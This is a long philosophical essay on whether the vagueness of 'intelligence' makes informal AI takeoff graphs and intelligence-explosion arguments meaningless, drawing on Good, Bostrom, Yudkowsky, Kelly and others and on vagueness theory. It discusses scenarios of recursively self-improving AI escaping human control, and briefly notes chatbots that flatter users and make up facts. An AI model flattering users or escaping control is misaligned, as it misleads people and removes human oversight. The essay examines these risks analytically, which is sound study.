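# Does the vagueness of "intelligence" make informal AI takeoff graphs and arguments useless?

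## The graphs, the scenarios and the complaint against them

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers who expect a fast takeoff often explain it with a rough graph of "intelligence" against time, in which a line climbs slowly, passes a mark for human beings and then shoots upward. Others use a story in which a machine matches a small child and a few hours later surpasses everyone alive. Critics reply that "intelligence" has no agreed definition and no unit, so these graphs and stories carry no information about the future.

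Three more terms come up throughout the dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. This is close to Google DeepMind's 2025 wording, but definitions differ. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), points out that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel does not tie AGI to human beings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. A takeoff could happen through an intelligence explosion, but human engineers could in principle also produce one themselves.

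### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

1. Suppose people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, meaning one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design machines better still.
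4. The process repeats, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good called the process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, and the philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the reasoning that Good left out. If a machine is better than humans at designing machines, it can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. Since humans designed the machine itself, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. If each machine uses this ability, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

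That gives a direction but no speed. A sequence can rise for ever and gain very little in total, as when each gain is half the size of the last. A steep curve needs a further assumption, and the usual one is what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of work by the designers, who are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or four years, within which the number of doublings has no limit. Chalmers then supposes that each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, so intelligence too passes every finite level within the four years. He adds that physics would stop the process somewhere, though probably well above the human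 range. The assumption about intelligence is less solid than the one about speed, because engineers can measure processing speed but nobody has said what it would mean to measure a 10 per cent gain in intelligence.

The argument is still in use. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that an AI system may soon be smart enough to develop its own successor, and that this could happen within two years (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). He compared it to a 3D printer that prints a finer print head for itself without outside help.

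### Three drawings

The best-known takeoff curve is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It plots the capability of a machine system against time, with no numbers on either axis. Three horizontal lines mark, from lowest to highest, the human baseline, the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and "strong superintelligence", which Bostrom describes as vastly greater than everything contemporary humanity can muster together. The curve starts below all three lines and rises through them. Along the way it passes a point Bostrom labels the "crossover", after which most of the effort that improves the system comes from the system itself.

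Bostrom drew the curve to ask how long the climb would take once a machine reached the human line, separately from when it would get there. He sorted the possible answers into slow takeoffs, lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones, lasting months or years, and fast ones, lasting minutes, hours or days. The horizontal axis could therefore have ordinary units of time, even though the vertical axis has no units. The exact shape of the curve seems to matter less. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, describes the shape as probably an example rather than a prediction.

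Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, used a simpler drawing in his lectures and reproduced it in his May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. It is a horizontal line running from less to more intelligent. He wrote that in everyday life people picture the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. His own version puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left, and the line extends far to the right. He contrasted it with a scale that some academics seemed to have in mind, on which mouse, chimp, idiot, average human, professor and Einstein are spaced far apart.

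Yudkowsky wanted to dislodge the idea that human genius lies near the top of what is possible. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander applied this to AI forecasting in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He argued that people expect AI to spend a long time crossing the human range because they treat the step from mouse to chimp as about equal to the step from an ordinary person to Einstein. If the human range is tiny, AI might cross it before anyone has adjusted. Because the line doesn't show time, this conclusion also requires assuming that AI progress covers equal stretches of the line in roughly equal times.

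The meaning of the distances is less clear than it looks. Yudkowsky described them as distances "in the space of brain designs", and put Einstein close to the village idiot because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. One reader replied under the original post on Overcoming Bias that mice have these too, so by the same test the distance from mouse to Einstein is tiny. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already objected in person when he saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, because he thought Einstein should be "way off on the right". It is hard to say whether Yudkowsky or Hofstadter was correct, because they may have been using different scales. Einstein would be close to the village idiot on a scale of anatomy but far from him on a scale of contributions to physics.

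Both ideas reached a wide public through two 2015 posts on Tim Urban's blog, Wait But Why. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, judged that they had soon become some of the most-read introductions to the subject. One of Urban's drawings plots human progress against time, with a small figure standing where the line turns upward, unable to see what is to its right. He gave the progress axis a joke unit, the amount of progress that would make a time traveller die of shock. He estimated that one unit took hunter-gatherers more than 100,000 years, farming societies about 12,000 years, and societies after the Industrial Revolution a couple of centuries.

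Another pair of pictures adapts Yudkowsky's line. The first shows intelligence as people imagine it, with a wide gap between the dullest human and Einstein. The second shows almost no gap, and an AI crosses it so quickly that it passes Einstein while observers are still amused by a machine only as smart as a dim human.

Urban's staircase has no time axis. Each step is a level of mental capacity, with animals on the lower steps and humans some way up. Urban writes that a machine two steps above us would exceed us by as much as we exceed chimpanzees, and one near the top by as much as we exceed ants. He adds that a machine might need years to climb one step from the chimpanzee's level but only hours once it is two steps above us, and that ten steps above us it might be jumping four steps every second. In the first of his two posts, he presents this as a story. A computer comes to understand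 the world as well as a four-year-old. Within an hour it produces a theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics, and 90 minutes later it is "170,000 times more intelligent than a human". Urban wanted people who never think about the subject to take some view of it, even if that view was total uncertainty.

### Four complaints in one

In its strongest form, the complaint is that nobody can say what intelligence is, or how to add it up across a chess program, a chimpanzee and a physicist. A line that shows it rising therefore doesn't show any particular quantity rising. On this view, someone drawing the graph could put the human mark anywhere on the axis and bend the curve any way they liked, no event could prove the graph wrong, and readers would be left with a feeling of alarm that they could mistake for a finding.

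This runs together four objections, and an answer to one of them can leave the others standing.

One complaint is that "intelligence" may have no definition, or may shift its meaning between one line of an argument and the next. The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski has made this objection to the case for superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a related charge against "human-level", which they call shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled. Mastery of chess once looked like a peak of human intellect, but when machines achieved it, people decided it had not been such a good test. If the standard moves like that, a forecast that AI will pass the human level may mean something different by the forecast date than it did when someone drew the graph.

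A perfect definition would not settle whether minds fall into a single order. A bat beats us at sonar and a calculator at arithmetic, and neither fact says who is ahead overall. The writer Kevin Kelly has made this the centre of his case against a superhuman takeover, and the forum writer Expertium (2025), in *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, wants people to give up the drawings because of it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel state the consequence for takeoff curves: unless intelligences form a linear order, whatever is growing exponentially on the vertical axis cannot be intelligence. Chalmers, who is on the other side, grants the dependence. His version of Good's argument assumes that there is such a thing as intelligence and that one can compare it between systems, and he says that without this assumption talk of greater-than-human AI makes no sense. (He goes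 on to look for a version of the argument that can do without it.)

Even if everyone agreed on the order, with the mouse below the chimp, the chimp below the human and the machine on top, that would not fix the distances between them. Stretching or compressing the upper part of the axis can make the same curve look steep or gentle without changing any mind's rank. An "explosion" on an axis without units might therefore reflect only the spacing its author chose. A participant in the reading group on Bostrom's chapter, writing under *Superintelligence 6*, wanted a quantitative sense of the scale on which the effort going into the machine was supposed to grow, and of where the crossover lay. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at a research institute devoted to superintelligence and largely agreed with Urban, raised a similar doubt about the progress curve. Whether 1985–2015 brought more progress than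 1955–1985 depends on what counts as progress. The later period may have brought more in information technology but not in energy and transport.

The last objection is that nothing on the graph can be checked, because it has no dates or thresholds and no observation would count against it. The same reading-group participant found Bostrom's arguments too qualitative to show that anything unusual would happen, or even to distinguish AI from other technologies. Urban is easy to criticize on this point because he insists that there is no way to know what a superintelligence would do. Unlike the other three, this objection has no special connection with the word "intelligence". A horoscope can be untestable even if it uses ordinary words, and a loosely worded forecast can still turn out clearly wrong if it comes with a date.

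### Meaning and truth

People who attack these graphs often have a different objection, that the predicted takeoff will not happen, or not so fast. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, complains that believers never explain how anyone would build a machine able to design cutting-edge successors. His evidence, that coding models could barely get past simple demonstrations, is now out of date, but his demand for a mechanism is fair. Muehlhauser objected more specifically to Urban's 90 minutes, because much knowledge comes from dealing with the world and some experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Urban himself reported a survey in which the median expert gave only a 10 per cent chance of a jump from AGI to superintelligence within two years, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty.

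All of these people understood the scenario well enough to doubt it. A critic cannot consistently call the graphs both meaningless and wrong, because a graph with no content cannot be wrong. Vagueness is also no reason to expect a slow takeoff or none, since a badly drawn curve may still describe something real. The reading-group participant who found Bostrom's case insufficient was careful to say that the claim itself might not be false. Likewise, the fact that a scenario makes sense is no evidence that it is likely.

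Good's own forecast is a small example of a vague claim that still had enough meaning to be false. According to Chalmers, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. "Ultraintelligent" is a very loose term, and philosophers could argue for years over which future machine would first deserve it. We can tell that the forecast was false without settling that question, because no machine in 2000 could far surpass every intellectual activity of every human being.

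## Vague, ambiguous and undefined words

The vagueness of Good's "ultraintelligent" did little harm to his forecast, but words can have other faults, and some can do more harm. These faults are easier to see in words that nobody is arguing about.

### Heaps, children and planets

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. *Vagueness* (Varzi, 2003) uses the example of "bald". Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly wasn't, but some people fall in between. Our use of the word doesn't set an exact number of hairs as the cutoff, so counting their hairs would not settle whether they are bald.

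Vagueness causes trouble when an argument moves by very small steps. The classic case is the heap paradox, or sorites, which historians usually credit to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding a single grain can't turn something that isn't a heap into one, so two grains don't make a heap either, nor do three. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. The argument also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, and removing a single grain can't change that, then one grain makes a heap too.

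The same pattern of argument would prove that AI can never reach the human level. A chess program from the 1950s was plainly below that level. One tiny improvement can't lift a system from below that level to it, so no number of tiny improvements can. We should reject this conclusion for the same reason we should reject the conclusion that there are no heaps.

Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets out the main theories. Epistemicists think there is a sharp boundary at some exact number of grains, but that we can't find out where it is. Degree theorists think truth comes in degrees, so each step can fall very slightly short of full truth, and the shortfalls add up. Supervaluationists call a sentence true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise, false if it is false on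 every one, and neither if the results differ. Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees about the two ends of the series and disagrees only about the middle.

The supervaluationist rule is also useful outside philosophy for testing whether a word's vagueness matters to a claim. The vagueness matters if the answer changes when the word is made precise in different reasonable ways, and the answer doesn't change for Good's forecast.

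An ambiguous word has two or more distinct meanings. "Child", for example, can mean a young person or anybody's son or daughter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the word in a bad argument: work is wrong for a child, and everybody is somebody's child, so work is wrong for everybody. The argument equivocates, because each premise is reasonable only on a different meaning of "child". Vagueness isn't the problem, since the argument would be just as bad if a law ended childhood at midnight on the eighteenth birthday. Ambiguity is also easier to remove than vagueness. A speaker can announce which meaning they intend, but they can't make the ordinary word "child" mean "under eighteen" just by intending it.

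A word may also lack an agreed definition. Before 2006, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, astronomers had no binding definition of "planet", and they kept discovering bodies that resembled the nine they already called planets. Two astronomers could have agreed on the mass and orbit of everything in the solar system and still counted different numbers of planets, without either making a mistake in reasoning. A better telescope would not have settled their disagreement. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight, including Jupiter, which was a planet even without the vote.

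### No definition, no truth?

"Intelligence" arguably has all of these faults, but the boldest version of the complaint needs only the last one.

1. "Intelligence" has no agreed definition.
2. A claim that uses a term without an agreed definition is neither true nor false.
3. So the claim that machine intelligence will take off is neither true nor false.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

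Some AI researchers have said things close to the first premise. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then on the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected several of their remarks in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* Pat Hayes, a past president of the AI society AAAI, was asked when human-level AI would arrive. He replied that he did not consider the question answerable, because he did not accept "human-level intelligence" as a meaningful notion. William Uther thought the term was not well defined, and Alan Bundy thought the concept was not "well formed". A good definition would satisfy Uther, but Hayes seems to doubt that there is anything to define. All three were also talking about the human level, which is only one point on the scale. Someone could reject the idea of a human level and still agree that a machine better than everyone at everything would be more intelligent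 than we are.

Muehlhauser pointed out that Legg and Hutter surveyed definitions of intelligence in 2007 and found that they converged on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. These definitions agree only in outline, so the first premise is close enough to true.

The second premise is much weaker, and the word "bald" is enough to refute it. There is no agreed number of hairs below which someone is bald, yet it is true that Picasso was bald. Two philosophical views could be used to defend the premise, but neither helps much. Frege and Russell held that logic does not apply to vague terms. If they are right, the critic can't use logic to draw conclusions about machine intelligence either. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler argued in 1979 that words like "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. If they are right, "Picasso was bald" is false, rather than neither true nor false.

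Muehlhauser's own example was the self-driving car, a phrase that people had used loosely since the 1930s. It was unclear whether the phrase covered a car that followed a buried cable, or a modified 1955 Studebaker that braked for obstacles by itself but could only make preprogrammed turns. In 1995 a car called Navlab drove itself for 98.2 per cent of a trip across the United States. By 2013 Google's car had covered more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but it still struggled with snow and difficult merges. Engineers didn't have to decide which of these was a self-driving car in order to make progress. They could measure accident rates and the share of the time that a car ran unassisted, and see both improve.

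Companies now carry paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, which count as self-driving on almost any definition. Someone who predicted in 2013 that there would be self-driving cars was therefore right, even though it is still unclear whether the Studebaker counts as one. The phrase was precise enough for that prediction, but it is too vague to settle when the first self-driving car appeared. That could have been in 1995, in 2005, when robotic cars finished a 132-mile off-road course given only the GPS coordinates of the route, or in some later year.

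"Species" is a similar case. One well-known definition groups organisms that can interbreed, but it doesn't apply to bacteria, which reproduce by dividing. Others use ancestry or visible differences, and biologists have not settled on one. The dodo is extinct under all of them, but the number of living bird species depends heavily on the definition.

Muehlhauser generalized from such cases, quoting Bertrand Russell's remark that one cannot start with anything precise and has to achieve precision along the way, and the physicist Milan Ćirković's observation that precise definitions usually come at the end of research in a field. Ćirković's example was "number", which mathematicians defined in the modern sense only in the twentieth century. By then people had been proving truths about numbers for more than two thousand years, and it would be very odd to say that none of those truths held until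 the definition arrived. The comparison is a bit too favorable to "intelligence", because people followed strict rules for calculating with numbers long before anyone defined them. But Muehlhauser also wrote that a term is useless if it carries no information, and he offered a working definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

The philosopher Peter Geach attacked something like the second premise in 1966. He used the name "Socratic fallacy" for the idea that you can't know you are applying a word correctly unless you can give a general criterion for it. "We know heaps of things", he wrote, without being able to define the terms we express them in. But Wolfsdorf, in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, also quotes the limit Geach put on this. People can work towards a definition if they broadly agree on examples, and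 they can judge examples if they agree on a definition. If they agree on neither, the discussion is futile, because they don't know whether they mean the same thing.

*Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* defends Socrates against the charge that he committed a fallacy. It argues that Plato had a demanding notion of knowledge, under which anyone who claims to know something must explain it. It is fair to demand this of an expert who claims to know that a takeoff is coming, but the demand doesn't make the expert's claim meaningless.

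The takeoff debate meets Geach's condition at the extremes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on agreed examples in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. They note that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none, and they use "intelligence" as a label for whatever it is about human brains that explains the difference. They compare it to fire. A person in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry, and people made fire long before anyone understood combustion. In the same way, people could build a dangerously intelligent machine without being able to define what they had built. If it did world-class science thousands of times faster than the best scientists, denying that it was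 "truly" intelligent would not reduce its effects.

I think this is right as far as it goes.

The comparison with fire shows that a thing can be real and dangerous before anyone defines it. It can't show that an AI takeoff will happen, which many critics doubt. A useful word can also refer to more than one thing. People recognized and traded jade for thousands of years before nineteenth-century chemists found that the word covered two different minerals.

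### Woolly definitions

Maciej Cegłowski's objection is subtler than the two-premise argument. In his Zagreb talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), he said under the heading "The Argument From Wooly Definitions" that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, the ability to understand and model human behaviour, skill with language, or the ability to predict the future correctly, depending on the context.

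He also worried about treating intelligence like the speed of a computer chip, so that any sufficiently smart mind could emulate a less intelligent one, however differently the two were built. His other worry was that if we can define intelligence only by pointing to ourselves, we don't know that it can be maximized. The human level might be a trade-off, and anything much smarter than us might be crippled by existential despair or spend all its time in contemplation.

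Matthew Graves answered him in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. He took the objection to be about equivocation, where an argument moves from A to B and from B to C but uses B in two different senses. Graves agreed that a lot of low-grade futurism does this, but he knew of no case where Bostrom did. He wrote that the best arguments do use vague terms, because nobody has a good formal understanding of the concepts, but that vague terms are not the same as ambiguous ones. He added that replacing phrases like "general intelligence" with paraphrases hardly changes the substance of the debate.

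Graves then gave a paraphrase. Human brains are good at solving many kinds of problem, using overlapping capacities, so more working memory or faster thinking helps with almost any demanding task. We are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, but we can't have a separate brain module for each, because our ancestors never needed any of them. Such general abilities are useful for strategy and invention, and so for winning conflicts. Computers also gain more than people do from working to improve their own thinking, because hardware and software are easier to improve than brains.

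This is a good reply to the charge of equivocation, because a reader can disagree with each sentence of the paraphrase without asking what "intelligence" means. It is a less complete reply to Cegłowski, who never mentioned equivocation. His list of meanings suggests that charge, but his doubts about emulation and trade-offs are about how minds work, so a paraphrase can't remove them. It can't settle, for example, whether greater problem-solving ability brings crippling despair with it.

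### Catching an equivocation

Graves was right that vague terms need not equivocate, but it is easy to build a takeoff argument that does.

1. AI systems get more intelligent every year, as their rising scores on exams and reasoning tests show, and they will soon be more intelligent than any human.
2. The more intelligent species controls the less intelligent one, which is why the fate of chimpanzees depends on us.
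3. So AI systems will soon control us.

The slip shows when "intelligent" is replaced in each step with what the evidence for that step supports. The evidence for the first step is about tests, so that step becomes "AI systems will soon score higher on tests than any human". The second step is about power over the world, meaning the ability to gather resources, make plans, build things and get others to cooperate. If "intelligent" means scoring well on tests, the second step claims that whoever does better on tests ends up in control, but chimpanzees did not lose their forests because humans had higher test scores. If it means having power over the world, the first step claims that AI systems will soon have more of that power than any human, which test scores alone don't establish. The argument needs one meaning that makes both steps believable, and its evidence doesn't supply one.

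More precise wording would not repair the argument. Even if someone measured test-taking skill to three decimal places and power in dollars, the argument would still need a premise connecting them, such as that systems which do very well on tests also become very good at planning, persuading and building. This claim about how abilities go together may be true, but using the single word "intelligent" for both allowed the argument to assume it without stating it.

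Published versions of the case for AI risk have faced a similar charge. In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon examined an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon concluded that the first premise is about general intelligence, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, roughly the skill of finding means to given ends. Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

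The crossing-out test supports Häggström on the logic. A machine far better than humans at achieving its ends might well escape our control, and being good at achieving ends seems compatible with having almost any ends. Both claims are about the same ability, so the argument doesn't depend on a change in the meaning of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon can still ask whether a machine could become that capable without also being able to reconsider its goals, but that is a question about minds, not about the argument's wording.

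### Sharpening a word for a purpose

Critics who dislike a loose word could ask for a better one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that can be used in its place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists his criteria for the replacement. It should be exact, similar enough to the old concept to serve the uses that matter, and fruitful, which means that it helps people state general laws or connects with theories that already work. Simplicity matters only for choosing between candidates that meet the other criteria equally well.

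The new concept doesn't have to cover exactly the same things as the old one. The everyday word "fish" once included whales, but biologists found a concept that excluded whales more useful. Carnap therefore judged an explication as better or worse for a purpose, rather than as correct or incorrect, and one loose word can have several good replacements.

Carnap's work on "confirmation" shows how an explication can reveal that a word is being used in two senses. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they can mean that H is likely given E (P(H | E) is above some threshold), or that E has made H more likely than it was before (P(H | E) > P(H)). Suppose clouds over a desert raise the chance of rain from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. The clouds confirm the hypothesis of rain in the second sense but not in the first, because rain is still unlikely. The philosopher Carl Hempel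 had shown that some plausible assumptions about confirmation absurdly imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found that some of these assumptions were about one meaning and some about the other.

Some vague concepts are harder to make precise than others. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) treats Alan Turing's account of computability as a model explication of "effective procedure", a method that a person or machine could follow mechanically. The paper finds it harder to explicate "feasible", meaning computable in practice, equally well. "Intelligence" may turn out to be more like "feasible". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) uses Carnap's criteria to examine what would make a good definition of intelligence.

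Peter Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that the original problem often came from confused wording, and that a clearer problem should take its place. Both points apply to takeoff. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, criticizes his discussion as vague and proposes to look only at the tasks involved in increasing intelligence, because performance on narrow tasks is easier to specify. That seems a sensible replacement when the question is whether AI can speed up its own development. Strawson's objection would apply if somebody proved that a system was excellent at those tasks and then concluded that it could also run a country.

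### From clear cases to a curve

An imprecise word can be good enough for a claim about clear cases, such as the claim that there will one day be machines far better than any human at every kind of intellectual work. A takeoff curve needs more precision because it shows the machine's level of intelligence at every moment, including the years when people would disagree about whether it had reached the human level, and its slope shows how fast that level is changing.

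Those disputed years make the length of a takeoff uncertain, because its starting point depends on the definition of "human-level". This matters least in the most extreme scenarios. If a machine went from the level of a small child to far beyond everyone alive in a single day, as in Urban's story, it would meet every reasonable definition of "human-level" within that day. Self-driving cars, by contrast, spent decades as borderline cases because they improved slowly.

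The slope of a takeoff graph is a harder problem. Carnap noticed that scientific concepts have often developed from sorting things ("warm"), to comparing them ("warmer than"), to measuring them ("25 degrees"). Agreement about clear cases only lets us sort. If a man had a full head of hair at twenty and is plainly bald at sixty, we know he lost his hair at some time in between, even without a definition of "bald". But to say that his baldness exploded at forty-five, we have to choose something to measure, and a count of hairs might give a curve of a different shape from the area of bare scalp.

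Even comparisons that use a vague word can lack a definite answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue, brightness and saturation. Both may be clearly red, yet there may be no answer to which is redder.

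## Ranking minds that are good at different things

Minds differ in many more respects than two patches of red do. In 2017 Kevin Kelly concluded from this that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If he was right, the human-level line in Bostrom's drawing doesn't mark anything a curve could cross.

### No ladder

Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made his case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He complained that technical people draw intelligence on a single scale, like loudness, that rises from a small animal to a genius and leaves room above the genius for something smarter. He compared this to drawing evolution as a ladder from fish to mammals to humans. Every living species has an equally long line of ancestors, so he preferred a disc-shaped chart, with humans on the rim beside cockroaches and ferns.

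He suggested trying to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla. Nobody has the evidence to do this, because zoologists have many measures for different kinds of thinking but no overall measure. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond human ability, but it is unintelligent in other ways. Similarly, a pocket calculator is extremely good at arithmetic but useless for everything else.

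Kelly also forecast that AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions, "but no one entity will do all we do better". His reason was the engineer's rule that you can't optimize everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. He added that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical thing that person does.

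This forecast doesn't fit well with the claim about meaning. If it makes sense to say that no machine will do everything better than we do, it also makes sense to say that one will, and such a machine would surely be smarter than humans. The forecast is therefore the more interesting claim, but the engineer's rule gives it only weak support. A chess program may always beat a general-purpose mind at chess, but that mind could also run the chess program. To surpass us, the general-purpose mind only has to beat humans, and evolution didn't optimize us for chess either.

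Kelly ended by allowing that he could be wrong, and that somebody might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a fuller version of the objection. Their definition of general intelligence, like most of those Legg and Hutter surveyed, is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To turn that into one number, someone would have to list the kinds of tasks, weight them, test the system on all of them and choose a formula for combining the results. Someone else could make about equally reasonable choices and get a very different number, and there would be no fact about which was right.

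The tasks and environments that seem natural to us for comparing intelligence also tend to favour us. We don't count it against our intelligence that we fail at almost everything in the deep sea or interstellar space, or that we can't chat with dolphins by echolocation. IQ tests wouldn't settle how to rank different minds either. Language models already score above the human average on them, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the scores are at best a sign of wider ability only in humans.

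Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A mind is familiar to the degree that it thinks as we do. A machine can be outwardly familiar but inwardly strange if it gives the answers a person would give but reaches them in a completely different way. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, tests only for outward familiarity. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and worse than us in others, and to mix insight with bizarre mistakes even within a single area.

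Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person notices, and a program that had labelled it correctly will mislabel it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding quite consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Many critics had concluded instead that the programs had never learned what the objects were.

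Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw a warning from this for both AI sceptics and AI boosters. Sceptics shouldn't treat one ridiculous mistake as proof that a system lacks general intelligence, since optical illusions often fool people and we don't conclude that people are stupid. Boosters shouldn't assume that a system with a high IQ score can do what a person with that score can do. Both mistakes come from imagining that all minds lie on a single line. If they did, an error that no human would make would put the machine below every human, and a brilliant test result would put it above most humans at everything.

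The philosopher Susan Schneider's *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) had already described the chatbots of the time as "savant systems", AI that is far better than people at some things and seriously deficient at others. They could write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also made up facts and flattered their users' opinions. She still counted them as general intelligences, because they could combine material from many subjects and handle images and speech as well as text. Kelly predicted that no AI would be general-purpose, so on Schneider's account that part of his forecast has failed.

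Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a machine that performs like a normal human on cognitive tasks, and she doubts that one will ever exist. Fixing a chatbot's deficiencies would leave it much faster and better read than any person, and she sees no reason why its designers would weaken it to fit a definition. If superintelligence comes, it may not follow a period in which machines are roughly like us, so people waiting for that period as a warning might never get it.

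### Three minds and three tests

The ranking of different minds can depend heavily on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose an AI system, a human and a chimpanzee take tests of three abilities, each marked out of 100, and a better AI system takes the same tests some years later.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system A | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| Human B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
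| Chimpanzee C | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Later AI system D | 95 | 90 | 70 |

B beats C on every test, so B has the higher average whatever weights we use. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at every ability considered and better at some. A and B both dominate C, although A's lead over C in planning is small.

Neither A nor B dominates the other. With equal weights, A averages 63.3 and B averages 60. If planning counts for half and the other two abilities for a quarter each, A drops to 52.5 and B is ahead. When mathematics and writing share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once planning carries about 38 per cent of the total.

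The ranking depends on the formula as well as the weights. The harmonic mean, an average that low scores pull down heavily, gives A about 41 and B 60 even when all three abilities count equally. Using any average also means treating ten marks in mathematics as worth the same as ten in writing. Dominance doesn't require this, because it depends only on who did better on each test.

D dominates B, and no choice of positive weights can change that.

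The supervaluationist rule for vague words works well here. It treats each reasonable set of weights as one way of making "smarter" precise. "B is smarter than C" is true on all of them, so it is simply true, and so is "D is smarter than B". "A is smarter than B" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. The result is a partial ranking, which orders some pairs and leaves others unordered. Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless would require that there be no ranking at all, whereas Chilson and Schwitzgebel need only the unordered pairs. They also accept one clear comparison, that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

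Real test scores show the same mixture. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied a public leaderboard that ranked 4,576 language models by their average score on six tests. They tried 10,000 random sets of weights for the tests. The model that led under equal weights lost first place in 38 per cent of them, and 23 models came first at least once. The equal-weights leader ranked only 441st in mathematics.

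The rest of the ranking was more stable. When Sha and Zhao dropped a test that largely duplicated another, the leader fell to fourth, but about 97 per cent of pairs of models stayed in the same order. When they kept just three tests that overlapped as little as possible, about 92 per cent of pairs did, though only five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten. So the weights often decide which of two strong models ranks higher, but they seldom put a weak model above a strong one. These were all language models, which are much more alike than a squirrel and a calculator.

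Adding more abilities makes dominance rarer. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so suppose we add a memory test on which C scores 80 and B scores 40. B no longer dominates C, and somebody could now choose weights that put the chimpanzee ahead. But those weights would be strange, because memory would have to count for more than the other three abilities combined, however we divided the remaining weight among them. If the three shared it equally, memory would need more than about 57 per cent of the total.

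Ranking minds could get much harder as the list of abilities grows. If scores on different abilities were completely unrelated, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds was better than the other at every ability would be one in four for three abilities but only one in 512 for ten. With the vast number of goals and environments that Chilson and Schwitzgebel have in mind, almost no pair could be ranked this way. A partial ranking is therefore useful only if abilities tend to rise together, and whether they do is an empirical question.

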